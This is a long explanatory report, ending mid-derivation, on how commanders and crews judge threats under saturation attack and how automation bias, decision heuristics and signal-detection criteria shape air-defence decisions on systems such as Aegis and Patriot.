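# Threat Perception and Automation Bias in Military Decision Support under Saturation Attack

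## What must a commander decide when many weapons arrive at once?

In a saturation attack, more missiles, drones or torpedoes arrive together than the defender can assess or engage one at a time. Warships and ground air-defence units meet such attacks with sensors, interceptors and decision aids. Decision aids are software that labels or ranks detected objects, or recommends action on them, while a person keeps some part in the decision. That person has to judge which objects are dangerous, often in seconds. Time pressure can distort this judgement, and so can automation bias, the psychologists' term for relying on software more than its accuracy warrants.

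A warship's crew gathers sensor data and decides whether to fire in a room called the combat information centre. The crew's basic unit of work is the track, the combat system's record of one detected object's position, speed, course, height and assigned identity. On US ships with Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence combat system, several officers and enlisted sailors share the job of identifying a track. A tactical action officer runs the watch and can order weapons released if the captain has delegated that authority.

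The Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, has a smaller crew. Its control station holds a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications operator, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). Several such stations report to a battalion centre, which the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2* describes as a truck-mounted shelter with two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant.

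### One track, from detection to the check

Suppose a ship's radar picks up an object flying towards it at 300 metres per second. Detection takes little human effort. The software forms a track, and on some US ships it also combines the returns of separate radars with intercepted radio emissions and identification replies, according to the Navy manual chapter *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

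Identification is harder. The crew, or the software if the crew has switched that function on, must decide what the object is and whose it is. One tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an allied jet with a broken or wrongly set transponder won't answer either, and an airliner cannot answer the encrypted military query at all. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee that reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war, found that the military IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises.

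*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual on how to treat a silent contact. The manual recommends sending as many aircraft as possible to look at it, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a crew would identify the same silent aircraft differently depending on how busy the ship is.

The team then carries out threat evaluation, judging whether the track is dangerous and how urgent it is compared with the others. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, studied this task for a US Navy research programme and counted about twelve variables that a decision maker would use if all of them were available. Two or three are rarely enough. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more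 of a threat, but plenty of harmless traffic flies between those heights. An aircraft that slows down at low height may be lining up an attack or doing something ordinary. The team can therefore also send a radio warning, illuminate the aircraft with radar or change the ship's course, and watch how the aircraft responds. An aircraft that does not respond to the warning may be hostile, or may have no radio that can receive it.

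If the track still looks dangerous, the combat system matches it with a weapon, a step that the Navy specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls threat-to-weapon pairing. Then someone decides whether to fire. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) reports that in a Patriot station, the officer identifies the track and makes this decision, while the assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. The displays colour friendly tracks green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red. A Patriot operator can still abort the missile in flight.

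Last, the crew checks the result. A vanished track may mean that the interceptor destroyed the object or only that the radar lost it, and debris can look like a surviving weapon for a while. The crew must decide whether to shoot again, and during a large attack it does so while other tracks are waiting at earlier steps.

### Three limits and a time budget

An attack can involve more weapons than the sensors can track, the interceptors can stop or the people can think about, and these three limits may differ.

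A modern ship's sensors can handle many targets at once. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists the Aegis radar's capacity as more than 100 targets. However, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, still recorded concerns in fiscal year 2025 about the reliability and software stability of the Aegis radar and display system. A launcher holds only a fixed number of interceptors, and some systems can guide only a few at once.

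The main limit is human attention. Hutchins and colleagues distinguish poor decisions caused by incomplete or ambiguous sensor data from those made because the person has no mental capacity left. A better radar helps with the first problem but may well worsen the second. At a dozen items of information per contact, eight contacts give a commander 96 values to keep in mind, many of them changing, and a radar following 100 tracks would supply about 1,200. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that several contacts at once easily exceed human memory.

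Limited time makes this worse. An object detected at distance *d* and closing at speed *v* arrives after *d/v* seconds. If *n* such objects arrive together and one person judges them in turn, that person has an average of *d/(nv)* seconds for each. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Incoming weapon | Closing speed | Detected at | Time to impact | Time each, if eight arrive together |
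|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 s | about 10 s |
| Faster missile | 900 m/s | 25 km | 28 s | about 3.5 s |
| Torpedo, slow-moving ship | 50 knots (26 m/s) | 5 km | about 195 s | about 24 s |

These figures are upper bounds, because the commander must decide by the last useful moment to fire, which comes well before impact. Hitting the slower missile at least 5 km away removes the last 17 of the 83 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 900 m/s needs about 6 seconds to travel that distance. That leaves about 61 seconds, or less than 8 for each of eight missiles, with no time reserved for a second shot.

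Bertuccelli, working from open sources for a course at MIT, estimated that Patriot takes 20 seconds to detect a ballistic missile, the crew takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the track, and selecting a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds. One short-range Iraqi missile of the period flew for three to four minutes. In a three-minute flight, the machine's steps would take 40 seconds and leave 140, enough for a crew to verify fourteen missiles at 10 seconds each but only two at 60 seconds each. These totals are rough because real crews overlap some of the steps. Verification presumably takes longer when a track is ambiguous, so a few doubtful tracks can use up the time that many clear ones would have needed.

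Operators also don't always divide their attention evenly among incoming missiles. Drzymala and colleagues list attentional tunnelling, in which an operator fixes on one piece of information and ignores the rest, among the known problems of Patriot crews. An operator who does this may spend no time at all on the eighth missile.

A commander has less time to decide how to respond to a torpedo than the 195 seconds in the table, because most of that time may go to finding out whether there is one. Sound travels through water at roughly 1,500 metres per second, so an active sonar echo from 5 km takes nearly seven seconds to return, while a radar echo from 25 km takes a fraction of a millisecond. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives a direction but no direct measure of distance. Layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound. False contacts are common, because sea life, wakes, the seabed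 and other ships' machinery can all resemble a threat on sonar, and torpedoes do not respond to IFF queries.

The usual response to a torpedo is to turn away and speed up. A ship running directly away at 30 knots cuts the closing speed of a 50-knot torpedo to 20 knots and lengthens the time to impact from 195 seconds to about 485. But the crew hears less, because the ship's propellers and the water rushing past its hull are far louder, and the turn leaves a patch of churned water that can return an echo. A false alarm also does less harm under water than in the air. Turning away from a school of fish disrupts a formation and perhaps wastes a decoy, whereas a missile fired at the wrong aircraft kills the people in it.

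### Who fires

Designers have responded to the shortage of time by changing the person's role. In one arrangement, which engineers call management by consent, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the shot. In another, called management by exception, it fires unless someone vetoes the shot. Military writing usually describes these two as having a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". In a third arrangement, a person switches the system on and it then operates without further human input.

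Patriot offers the first two. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes them from more than 35 years' experience with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode a human operator must authorise the engagement. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator halts it. Aegis has close equivalents, which Kahn and colleagues set beside Patriot's from public documents:

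| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| The crew assigns each track's identity | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software assigns the identity | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats; a person must fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires on threats that meet set parameters; a person can halt it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

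"Doctrine" has a narrow technical meaning in the Aegis column. Operators write what the Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* calls doctrine statements, which define automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A commander who activates one has decided how to treat a class of objects, possibly hours before any of them appears. The commander still exercises judgement, but does so before anyone knows what the ambiguous track will look like.

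Identification and firing have separate settings, which the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* listed separately as early as 1987. So a crew can have the power to approve every shot while the software makes every identification. The officer then approves an attack on a track already marked as hostile. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of Patriot's mistaken engagements in 2003, a person in semi-automatic mode confirmed a shot at a misidentified track.

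*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces American automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic air attack. The first systems generated tracks and suggested which defences could reach them, and people gave the orders. In the 1980s, Patriot and Aegis added automatic modes that did not need an operator's consent for each shot, for raids large enough to overwhelm the operators. With a time budget of three and a half seconds per missile, approving shots separately gives an operator little chance to check any of them.

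The Army at first directed Patriot units not to use automatic mode, and Hawley thought that was right for engagements against aircraft. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's control logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, which mostly ran itself once someone authorized it. Few harmless objects fly that high, whereas Patriot's airspace is full of them. But an engagement against a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step, and after Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. The Defense Science Board later judged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, but that this protocol was a poor match for a war with few missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties.

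US policy allows for this. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the targets are objects such as missiles and not people. Deveraux (2026) finds that existing guidance covers how the military develops and approves autonomous weapons but leaves a gap on how units should employ them, which is what matters to a commander choosing a mode at sea. The practice is already well established. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx close-range gun among systems that can engage under defined conditions without a person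 triggering each shot.

The line between a veto and a complete handover is less firm than it appears in the table. A veto is useful only if the operator can notice an error, understand it and act before the missile leaves. That seems feasible with one track and 80 seconds, but with eight tracks and 28 seconds the operator has in practice handed over firing, whatever the mode is called. A critique in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, similarly objects to "loop" language for implying a continuous human oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. Training matters as well as time. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

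### Names for the errors

A commander can miss a real threat by judging it harmless, or raise a false alarm by judging a harmless or friendly object a threat. Requiring more evidence before calling a track a threat reduces false alarms but adds misses, and requiring less does the reverse. Only a better ability to tell threats from other objects reduces both errors.

Failing to fire and firing at the wrong target seldom do equal harm. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while launching one at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. Based on those estimates, a crew should fire even when it is quite unsure that a track is hostile. However, the second estimate assumes a military aircraft, and an airliner would raise it by a factor of thirty or more.

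Decision aids add errors that come from relying on them. Kahn and colleagues divide this automation bias into two forms. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no warning, as when the software does not flag a small, slow drone and the operator never examines it. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong output despite contradicting evidence, as when an operator confirms a track labelled "missile" although its height and speed fit a friendly jet. In air defence, an omission error usually results in a miss, while a commission error can result in either a miss or an attack on a friendly aircraft, since the software may label an enemy friendly or a friend hostile.

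Automation bias means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose an aid labels 95 of 100 tracks correctly and an unaided operator labels 80 correctly. An operator who always follows the aid will mislabel five, but may still be relying on it sensibly. Those five errors show bias only if the operator had usable evidence against the aid and gave it too little weight, or had time to look for such evidence and did not. A saturation attack may leave no time to look, which makes automation bias hard to distinguish from a reasonable decision to trust the aid that turned out to be wrong.

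Crews do not seem to rank automation bias high. Drzymala and colleagues asked Patriot soldiers to order eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias came second from last, with 3.0. The warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about automation bias more than the others did. The study had usable rankings from only 26 people, too few to compare groups statistically, but the people who know a system's faults best may well be the most alert to overtrust.

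The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an aid's advice when it deserves trust. Kahn and colleagues describe such a bias in the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after reporting that it was descending, while the ship's Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. The label may not fit, because a crew can reject a reading only after taking it in. The crew may instead have misread the display under stress, a problem that needs a different remedy from disbelief.

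## How do people judge threats when time is short?

An officer with eight seconds to assess a track cannot work through every possible explanation of it. Textbook decision analysis requires listing all the options, choosing the dimensions on which to compare them, weighting each dimension and rating every option on each one. Hutchins and colleagues regard this as unrealistic for anyone who must decide quickly. Experienced officers instead recognise a familiar pattern, build a story that explains the evidence, or check a few cues in order of importance. A cue is a piece of evidence about a track, such as its height or the type of radar it is using.

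### Recognition and stories

Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, describes recognition-primed decision making, in which a person matches the present situation to remembered ones. From the match, the person recognizes which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next and an action that has worked before. In the simplest case, the person takes that action. In harder cases, the person first imagines carrying it out to look for problems, then adjusts it or moves on to the next most typical response if there are any. The person considers options one at a time rather than comparing them side by side.

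Officers turn to story-building when facts are missing or contradict each other. The idea comes from research on jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a narrative of causes and intentions and then choose the verdict that fits it. An officer might explain an aircraft that slows down at low altitude and ignores radio warnings as a pilot lining up an attack, or as a civilian without the right radio looking for an oil platform. Jurors trust a story more if it covers most of the evidence, is coherent and has no plausible alternative, and Hutchins and colleagues expect the same of officers.

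Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, studied how often naval officers use different methods to make decisions. Hutchins and colleagues give the counts from an earlier report by members of Kaempf and Klein's group, who analysed 14 real incidents involving commanders in the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers. They found 183 decisions. Of these, 103 were assessments of the situation, and officers reached about 87% of them by matching features and the other 13% by building a story. The remaining 80 decisions were about what to do. Officers made 95% of those by recognition and compared several options in only 5%, or about four decisions. Only 20 of the 80 were meant to resolve the situation. In the other 60, officers sought more information, managed resources or moved into a better position.

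These shares show how officers reached their decisions, not how often they were right. An officer who recognised the wrong pattern is still counted as a case of recognition. Analysts also had to infer the method from accounts of each incident, and an officer who weighed two options for a second or two may not have mentioned it.

In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, St. John (1998) tested a prediction of the recognition model. If experts recognise a situation and recall the response that goes with it, a list of suggested responses on the screen should make no difference to them. Sixteen US Navy officers looked at snapshots of air-warfare displays for up to 15 seconds each, gave any order they chose or none, and rated the aircraft's threat from 1 to 7. St. John kept the eight aircraft the same and changed the list. One version always offered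 the full range of responses, up to engagement, while another offered only the five mildest when the aircraft was presumed to be commercial.

The list influenced the officers' orders for those aircraft, and it influenced the eight most experienced officers as much as the other eight. It had no reliable effect on orders for presumed enemy aircraft, and threat ratings did not shift with the list in either case. The officers' reading of the situation therefore seems fairly independent of the list, as Klein's model predicts, but their choice of action seems less so.

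### What officers look at first

Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise a series of studies of the cues themselves. The participants were US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years' air-defence experience at sea. The researchers weighted 18 cues by how often people used them and how early they looked at them. A typical participant used between 6 and 13. The six heaviest, in order, were these:

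| Order | Cue | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Origin | The country the aircraft most likely came from |
| 2 | IFF mode | Coded replies that suggest a friendly or neutral aircraft |
| 3 | Intelligence report | Warnings or background from outside the ship's own sensors |
| 4 | Altitude | Approximate height, and whether it is changing |
| 5 | Airlane | Nearness to a known commercial route |
| 6 | Electronic emissions | The type of radar the aircraft is using |

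Speed and distance, which determine how long the crew has to respond, are not among the top six factors. Neither are course, manoeuvres or whether the ship is within range of the aircraft's weapons. Officers mostly try to establish whose aircraft it is before they judge how soon it could do harm. That makes sense over a gulf full of airliners, but it would help less against missiles, which don't follow airlanes or answer IFF queries.

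Participants began by guessing the type of aircraft, and the guess determined which cues they examined and what values they expected. Liebhaber and Feher call this set of expectations a template. A template for an airliner might include an altitude above 20,000 feet, a position on an airlane and a low starting threat rating. Participants seemed to check origin and IFF together, then intelligence, altitude and airlane, then emissions. In the model Liebhaber and Feher built from these findings, an officer checks six cues and looks at more only if any of the six is unexpected.

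Each value also raises or lowers the threat rating. Near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to a rating on a scale of 1 to 7, and 500 knots adds 1.8. A program that followed these rules produced ratings that correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the participants' ratings.

One surprising value in a heavily weighted cue often changed a participant's rating of how dangerous an aircraft was, regardless of the other cues. The number of cues participants examined was unrelated to their ratings.

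### One aircraft and four cues

In an extreme version of this method, which psychologists call *take the best*, a person finds the most reliable cue available, does what it indicates and ignores the others. It is one of several "fast-and-frugal" rules, named for needing little time and little information. *Decision rules for pictorial threat classification* (Bryant, 2009) adapted it to sorting aircraft into friends and foes, for research at a Canadian defence laboratory.

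His simulated aircraft differed in four features, each of which indicated identity only with some probability. Half of the aircraft were friends. Consider one with an extended cockpit, a flexed tail, swept wings and a cone-shaped nose. A person following the short rule would go through these steps:

1. Look at the cockpit, the most reliable cue. If it is extended, answer "friend"; if it is a bubble, answer "foe". Stop.
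2. If the cockpit is not visible, look at the tail. If it is raised, answer "friend"; if it is flexed, answer "foe". Stop.
3. If the tail is not visible either, use the wings, then the nose. If nothing is visible, guess.

The cockpit is extended, so the answer is "friend", after one look. The full calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

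| Cue | Friends that have it | Foes that have it | Running odds, friend to foe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended cockpit | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 |
| Flexed tail | 20% | 80% | 2.25 to 1 |
| Swept wings | 30% | 70% | 0.96 to 1 |
| Cone-shaped nose | 40% | 60% | 0.64 to 1 |

Final odds of 0.64 to 1 mean a 39% chance that the aircraft is a friend, so the short rule's answer, "friend", is the less likely one. If the cockpit had been hidden, a person using the same rule would have checked the tail next and answered "foe".

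However, this aircraft is unusual, because with these four cues the two methods disagree only if all three weaker cues contradict the strongest, which happens for about one aircraft in eighteen. Bryant calculated that the one-cue rule could classify 90.0% of the aircraft in his training set correctly and the full calculation 90.2%. The one-cue rule ignored three-quarters of the evidence but was almost as accurate, because its cue was so much better than any of the others.

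But the rule is only as accurate as its first cue. If enemies began flying aircraft with extended cockpits and the reliability of the cockpit cue fell from 90% to 60%, anyone who kept using the rule would be right 60% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who judged by the tail alone. IFF ranks second on the Navy list, and its military mode performed badly in the 2003 war.

Forty-eight volunteers, mostly laboratory staff and students, learned the task in two sessions of 300 aircraft each. Their answers fitted the one-cue rule in 40 of the 96 sessions, the Bayesian calculation in 27, simple or weighted counts of the cues in 26, and none of these in three. Twenty-nine volunteers used a different method in their second session. By the end of training, the volunteers judged only about 80% of the aircraft correctly, well short of what any of these rules would have achieved.

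In Bryant's earlier experiments on simulated air threats, moderate time pressure barely changed what people did, although he had expected it to push them towards the short rule. When people had only four seconds per aircraft, most used one cue or guessed, whereas those with ample time mostly preferred methods that used every cue. One person facing eight fast missiles detected at 25 km would have a similar limit of three and a half seconds for each. Bryant (2010) later found in *Combat Identification Decision Making* that giving people a competing second task did not change the share who used the short rule.

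In Bryant's second 2009 experiment, which used pictures of soldiers instead of aircraft, the volunteers' method depended heavily on which cue stood out. When the uniform was the most reliable cue, 35 of the 48 volunteers used the one-cue rule and 4 matched the Bayesian calculation. When the less noticeable helmet was the most reliable, 5 used the one-cue rule and 30 matched the calculation. Bryant had not predicted this. His explanation is that people who find a good cue at first glance stop looking for others. If so, the layout of a display could affect how much evidence an officer uses.

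### When a quick judgement does better

In a simulated naval task, Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) found that people who scanned information quickly and selectively made better decisions than those who deliberated systematically. Psychologists call the quicker approach, which involves considering few alternatives and doing little review, hypervigilant decision making. Many had treated it as a form of panic.

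*Impact of Missing Information and Strategy on Decision Making Performance* (Sealy and Feigh, 2021), a Georgia Tech study, gave 30 people the role of an anti-air warfare coordinator. In each trial they chose the more threatening of two targets under time pressure, with some of the targets' values missing. Height mattered most, then speed, then size, and distance from a neutral air corridor also counted. Participants learned this order beforehand and trained until their accuracy stopped improving. In some later trials they also had to record what they assumed about each missing value: above a threshold, below it, irrelevant or unsure.

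Participants chose fastest and most accurately when they knew the same attributes of both targets. Knowing the height of one target and the speed of the other helped much less, because it gave them nothing to compare. Having more information overall improved accuracy on hard trials but reduced it on easy ones.

Sealy and Feigh then compared the most accurate tenth of participants with the least accurate tenth. The top group was right 90 to 97% of the time and routinely ignored the less important attributes, while the bottom group was right about 80 to 85% of the time and tried to estimate nearly every missing value. The bottom group made worse choices even when their estimates were accurate.

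The three most accurate participants averaged nearly ten seconds per choice, against just under eight for the three least accurate, and their times varied much more from trial to trial. They seem to have left out minor cues and spent the time on difficult cases. This comparison is only suggestive because each group had just three of the 30 participants, and Sealy and Feigh picked the groups by accuracy rather than experience.

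These experiments suggest that a shortcut works well when a few cues carry most of the information, the person knows which ones they are and those cues are available. It fails when the best cue is missing or no longer informative, or when several weaker cues all contradict it. The Navy's research scenarios had many of the features that make shortcuts fail. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes a simulated Persian Gulf in which friendly, neutral and hostile countries all flew modern Western equipment, so a radar signature was much less useful for identifying which country an aircraft belonged to.

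### First impressions and mixed-up tracks

Those scenarios were part of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a programme the US Navy began after the losses involving USS Stark and USS Vincennes. Hutchins and Kowalski ran ten pilot teams through three scenarios each, and naval experts recorded 148 mistakes. The largest category, with 33 mistakes, was losing the tactical picture, meaning that the team no longer knew what was where. Another 21 were messages within the team that nobody acted on. Teams issued warnings late ten times and too early twice.

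In a follow-up with six pairs of commanding officers and tactical action officers, Hutchins and colleagues used four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention. Tactically significant errors averaged 14 and ranged from 9 to 22. The officers carried out only about half of the actions their rules required. Most errors were omissions, and the researchers attributed many of them to overloaded memory and attention. Unfamiliar equipment probably also contributed, since the pilot teams had improved from one scenario to the next.

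The memory errors were often simple. Officers forgot whether they had warned an aircraft or how it had responded, and they reported an aircraft as turning away when it was still approaching. In one pilot scenario, team members repeatedly used a neutral track's number to refer to an aircraft already declared hostile, even when giving orders. Someone could have judged both aircraft correctly and still sent the order to the wrong one.

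Officers in TADMUS also made errors of judgement, according to *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*. Some kept their first threat assessment through a whole scenario whatever new information arrived, which the researchers called a framing error. Officers also judged a track on evidence that did not belong to it, such as old data, their assessment of a similar track or the outcome of an unrelated event.

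Liebhaber and Feher's studies suggest how a first impression persists. When participants saw conflicting data, they showed no sign of changing templates. They fitted the data into the template they already had, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the conflict. For example, an officer might decide that an airliner has strayed from its airlane to avoid bad weather. The officer might well raise the threat rating, but would still treat the aircraft as an airliner and check the cues that matter for airliners. People may therefore be quicker to change their minds about how dangerous something is than about what it is. Liebhaber and Feher did not study how templates form or what triggers them, so a stronger contradiction might still lead people to change templates.

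Holding on to a first judgement can be reasonable. If good evidence makes an aircraft 95% likely to be an airliner, an officer who sees one odd reading should still think it is probably an airliner. Holding on becomes an error when the contrary evidence adds up and the officer explains away each piece separately.

The order in which information arrives can also change people's judgements. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues (1996) found this effect in Army Patriot officers, and Perrin and colleagues (2001) found it in naval officers, as Liebhaber and Feher report. Order makes no difference in a correct calculation, and the four cues in Bryant's example multiply to 0.64 in any order. But if two officers each have time for only one cue, the one who sees the cockpit gets odds of 9 to 1 for a friend, and the one who sees the tail gets 4 to 1 for a foe. They reach opposite conclusions about the same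 aircraft, though neither has reasoned badly. With unlimited time they should agree, unless the first officer explains away the tail to fit the earlier judgement.

Most of the evidence on how people combine cues comes from tasks simpler than judging threats under time pressure. Rehak, Taylor and colleagues (2010) reviewed the research for the Canadian military in *Cue Integration in Dynamic Decision Making* and found little on situations that change while the person is deciding. They had to infer much of their account from experiments in which the situation stayed the same.

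### Several similar tracks at once

A crew facing eight of the slower missiles has 61 seconds available. Even if it checks only the six main cues for each missile, it has about 1.3 seconds per reading and no time left to give orders, so some cues will go unread. In Liebhaber and Feher's model, officers look further whenever something surprises them. If they do, one odd track also takes time from the other seven, and some of those may get only a single glance.

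Changes in a contact's behavior are especially hard to follow. If the display gives only current values, an officer must remember that an aircraft was at 14,000 feet to notice that it has dropped to 10,000 feet a minute later. Hutchins and colleagues think that even three or four contacts a minute may be too many to follow this way. Similar contacts presumably make this harder, since two aircraft at nearly the same height and speed are easier to confuse than an airliner and a helicopter.

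Under that pressure, an officer may be tempted to judge one track and copy the answer to the rest. Suppose all eight are the same kind of object and the officer is right about any single track 90% of the time. Copying then leaves the average number of errors unchanged but concentrates them in rarer, much larger failures. An officer who judges each track independently makes 0.8 errors on average, gets all eight right 43% of the time, and almost never gets all eight wrong. An officer who copies the first answer also averages 0.8 errors, but gets all eight right 90% of the time and all eight wrong 10% of the time.

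Copying one track's label to the rest of its group is often reasonable, because objects that fly together usually belong together, and coordinated activity is one of the 18 cues on the Navy list. But it causes errors when the group is mixed. If seven tracks are missiles and the eighth is a friendly jet returning to its carrier, any single label is wrong for at least one of them. The jet may be answering IFF queries correctly the whole time, but that only helps if someone checks its reply separately.

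## Why can everything, or nothing, look threatening?

After reading the cues that time allows, an officer must still decide whether they add up to a threat. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, treats a yes-or-no judgement as a comparison between uncertain evidence and a cut-off. Psychologists first used it to study the limits of the senses, according to *Beyond detection rate*. In the theory, how well a person can tell threats from harmless objects is separate from how much evidence that person wants before calling something a threat. An officer can come to want far more or far less evidence without panicking.

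### Setting the criterion

Suppose that an officer sums up everything known about a track in one score, with higher scores for tracks that look more dangerous. Harmless tracks score 0 on average, and threats average d′ ("d-prime"). Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap, and a lost airliner can outscore a missile barely detected by radar. The distance between the averages, d′, measures discrimination. When d′ is 2, a randomly chosen threat outscores a randomly chosen harmless track 92% of the time. When d′ is 1, that happens 76% of the time, and when d′ is 0, the scores are no better than chance at telling threats from harmless tracks.

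The officer calls a track a threat if its score is above a cut-off, called the criterion. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The best criterion therefore depends on how harmful each error is and on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are threats. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window to decide whether to cycle or drive. A commuter who hates getting wet should drive even when the sky is only a little grey.

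The criterion with the lowest average cost is:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

β = (odds that a track is harmless) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The formula comes from comparing the heights of the two curves. At a score of x, the threat curve is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the harmless one. The officer should call the track a threat when that ratio is greater than β, so setting the ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the criterion.

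Suppose that 1% of tracks on a quiet patrol are hostile, d′ is 2, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The odds that a track is harmless are 99 to 1, so β is 99 × 0.1, or 9.9. Dividing the natural logarithm of β, 2.29, by d′ and adding half of d′ puts the criterion at 1.15 + 1 = 2.15. About 44% of threats and 1.6% of harmless tracks score higher than that. The table repeats the calculation for an attack in which half the tracks are hostile, and for an officer whose d′ has fallen to 1 because of haste.

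| Situation | d′ | Tracks that are hostile | Criterion | Threats caught | Harmless tracks accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 2 | 1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| Under attack | 2 | 50% | −0.15 | 98% | 56% |
| Quiet patrol, in haste | 1 | 1% | 2.79 | 4% | 0.3% |
| Under attack, in haste | 1 | 50% | −1.80 | 99.7% | 96% |

The hurried officer misses 96% of threats on patrol and calls 96% of harmless tracks threats under attack, yet applies the same standard of proof in both cases. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the officer should call a track a threat whenever the chance that it is hostile is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The officer follows that rule in every row of the table. When d′ is 2, for example, a threat and a harmless track are equally likely to score exactly 1, so that score gives no information and the chance that the track is hostile stays at the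 base rate. The base rate is 1% on patrol and 50% under attack, so the officer calls the track harmless on patrol and a threat under attack.

Time pressure could easily halve d′. The combined d′ of several independent cues is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so four cues with a d′ of 1 each give a combined d′ of 2. People take shortcuts under time pressure, and an officer who has time to use only one of the four cues has a d′ of 1.

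As d′ shrinks, the term ln(β)/d′ grows, and the verdict depends more on expectation. The patrol and attack criteria give different verdicts on about 54% of tracks with d′ at 2, and on about 96% with d′ at 1. In haste, with d′ at 1, looking at the evidence lowers the average loss from errors by only about 1%, whether the comparison is, under attack, with calling every track a threat or, on patrol, with calling none a threat. With d′ at 2, the reduction is about 28% in both situations.

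How much worse a miss is than a false alarm matters as much as the base rate. If a miss were 990 times as bad, the best criterion on quiet patrol would be the same as in the attack above. Bertuccelli's estimates for Patriot, thousands of deaths from a miss and fewer than ten from a false alarm, imply a ratio of more than 100. Even at 100, an officer on quiet patrol with a d′ of 2 should label 16% of harmless tracks as threats. That rate would be unacceptable to any navy if the label meant firing at the track. On patrol it more often means sending a radio warning or taking a closer look, which does little harm. The decision to fire needs its own, stricter criterion.

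The bell curves are also a simplification. The evidence from a correct IFF reply is so strong that a crew can nearly ignore the base rate. The base rate matters most when the evidence about a track is weak or mixed.

### Criteria that do not fit the situation

A crew that treats nearly everything as hostile, or nearly nothing, may therefore be reasoning consistently from poor evidence. To show that the crew's judgement was distorted, an investigator would have to establish that its criterion did not fit the odds it faced and the consequences of error. Such a mismatch can arise in at least two ways.

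An officer can be slow to change the criterion when an attack begins or ends. If an officer with a d′ of 2 keeps the patrol criterion after an attack begins, the officer catches 44% of the missiles instead of 98%. If the officer keeps the attack criterion after the attack ends, 56% of harmless tracks look like threats instead of 1.6%. Either mistake makes the average loss from errors about eight times what it would be with the right criterion.

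Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, studied how people follow sudden changes of this kind. Observers sorted tilted ellipses into two categories and saw the correct answer after each one. Every 80 to 120 trials, the researchers changed the share of each category without warning, to a value between 20% and 80%. The observers seemed to estimate the share by averaging recent cases, giving the latest ones the most weight, and their estimates leaned towards equal odds. A more elaborate statistical model fitted about as well, but Norton and colleagues considered the averaging model more biologically plausible.

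Such an average works like this:

new estimate = α × latest case + (1 − α) × old estimate

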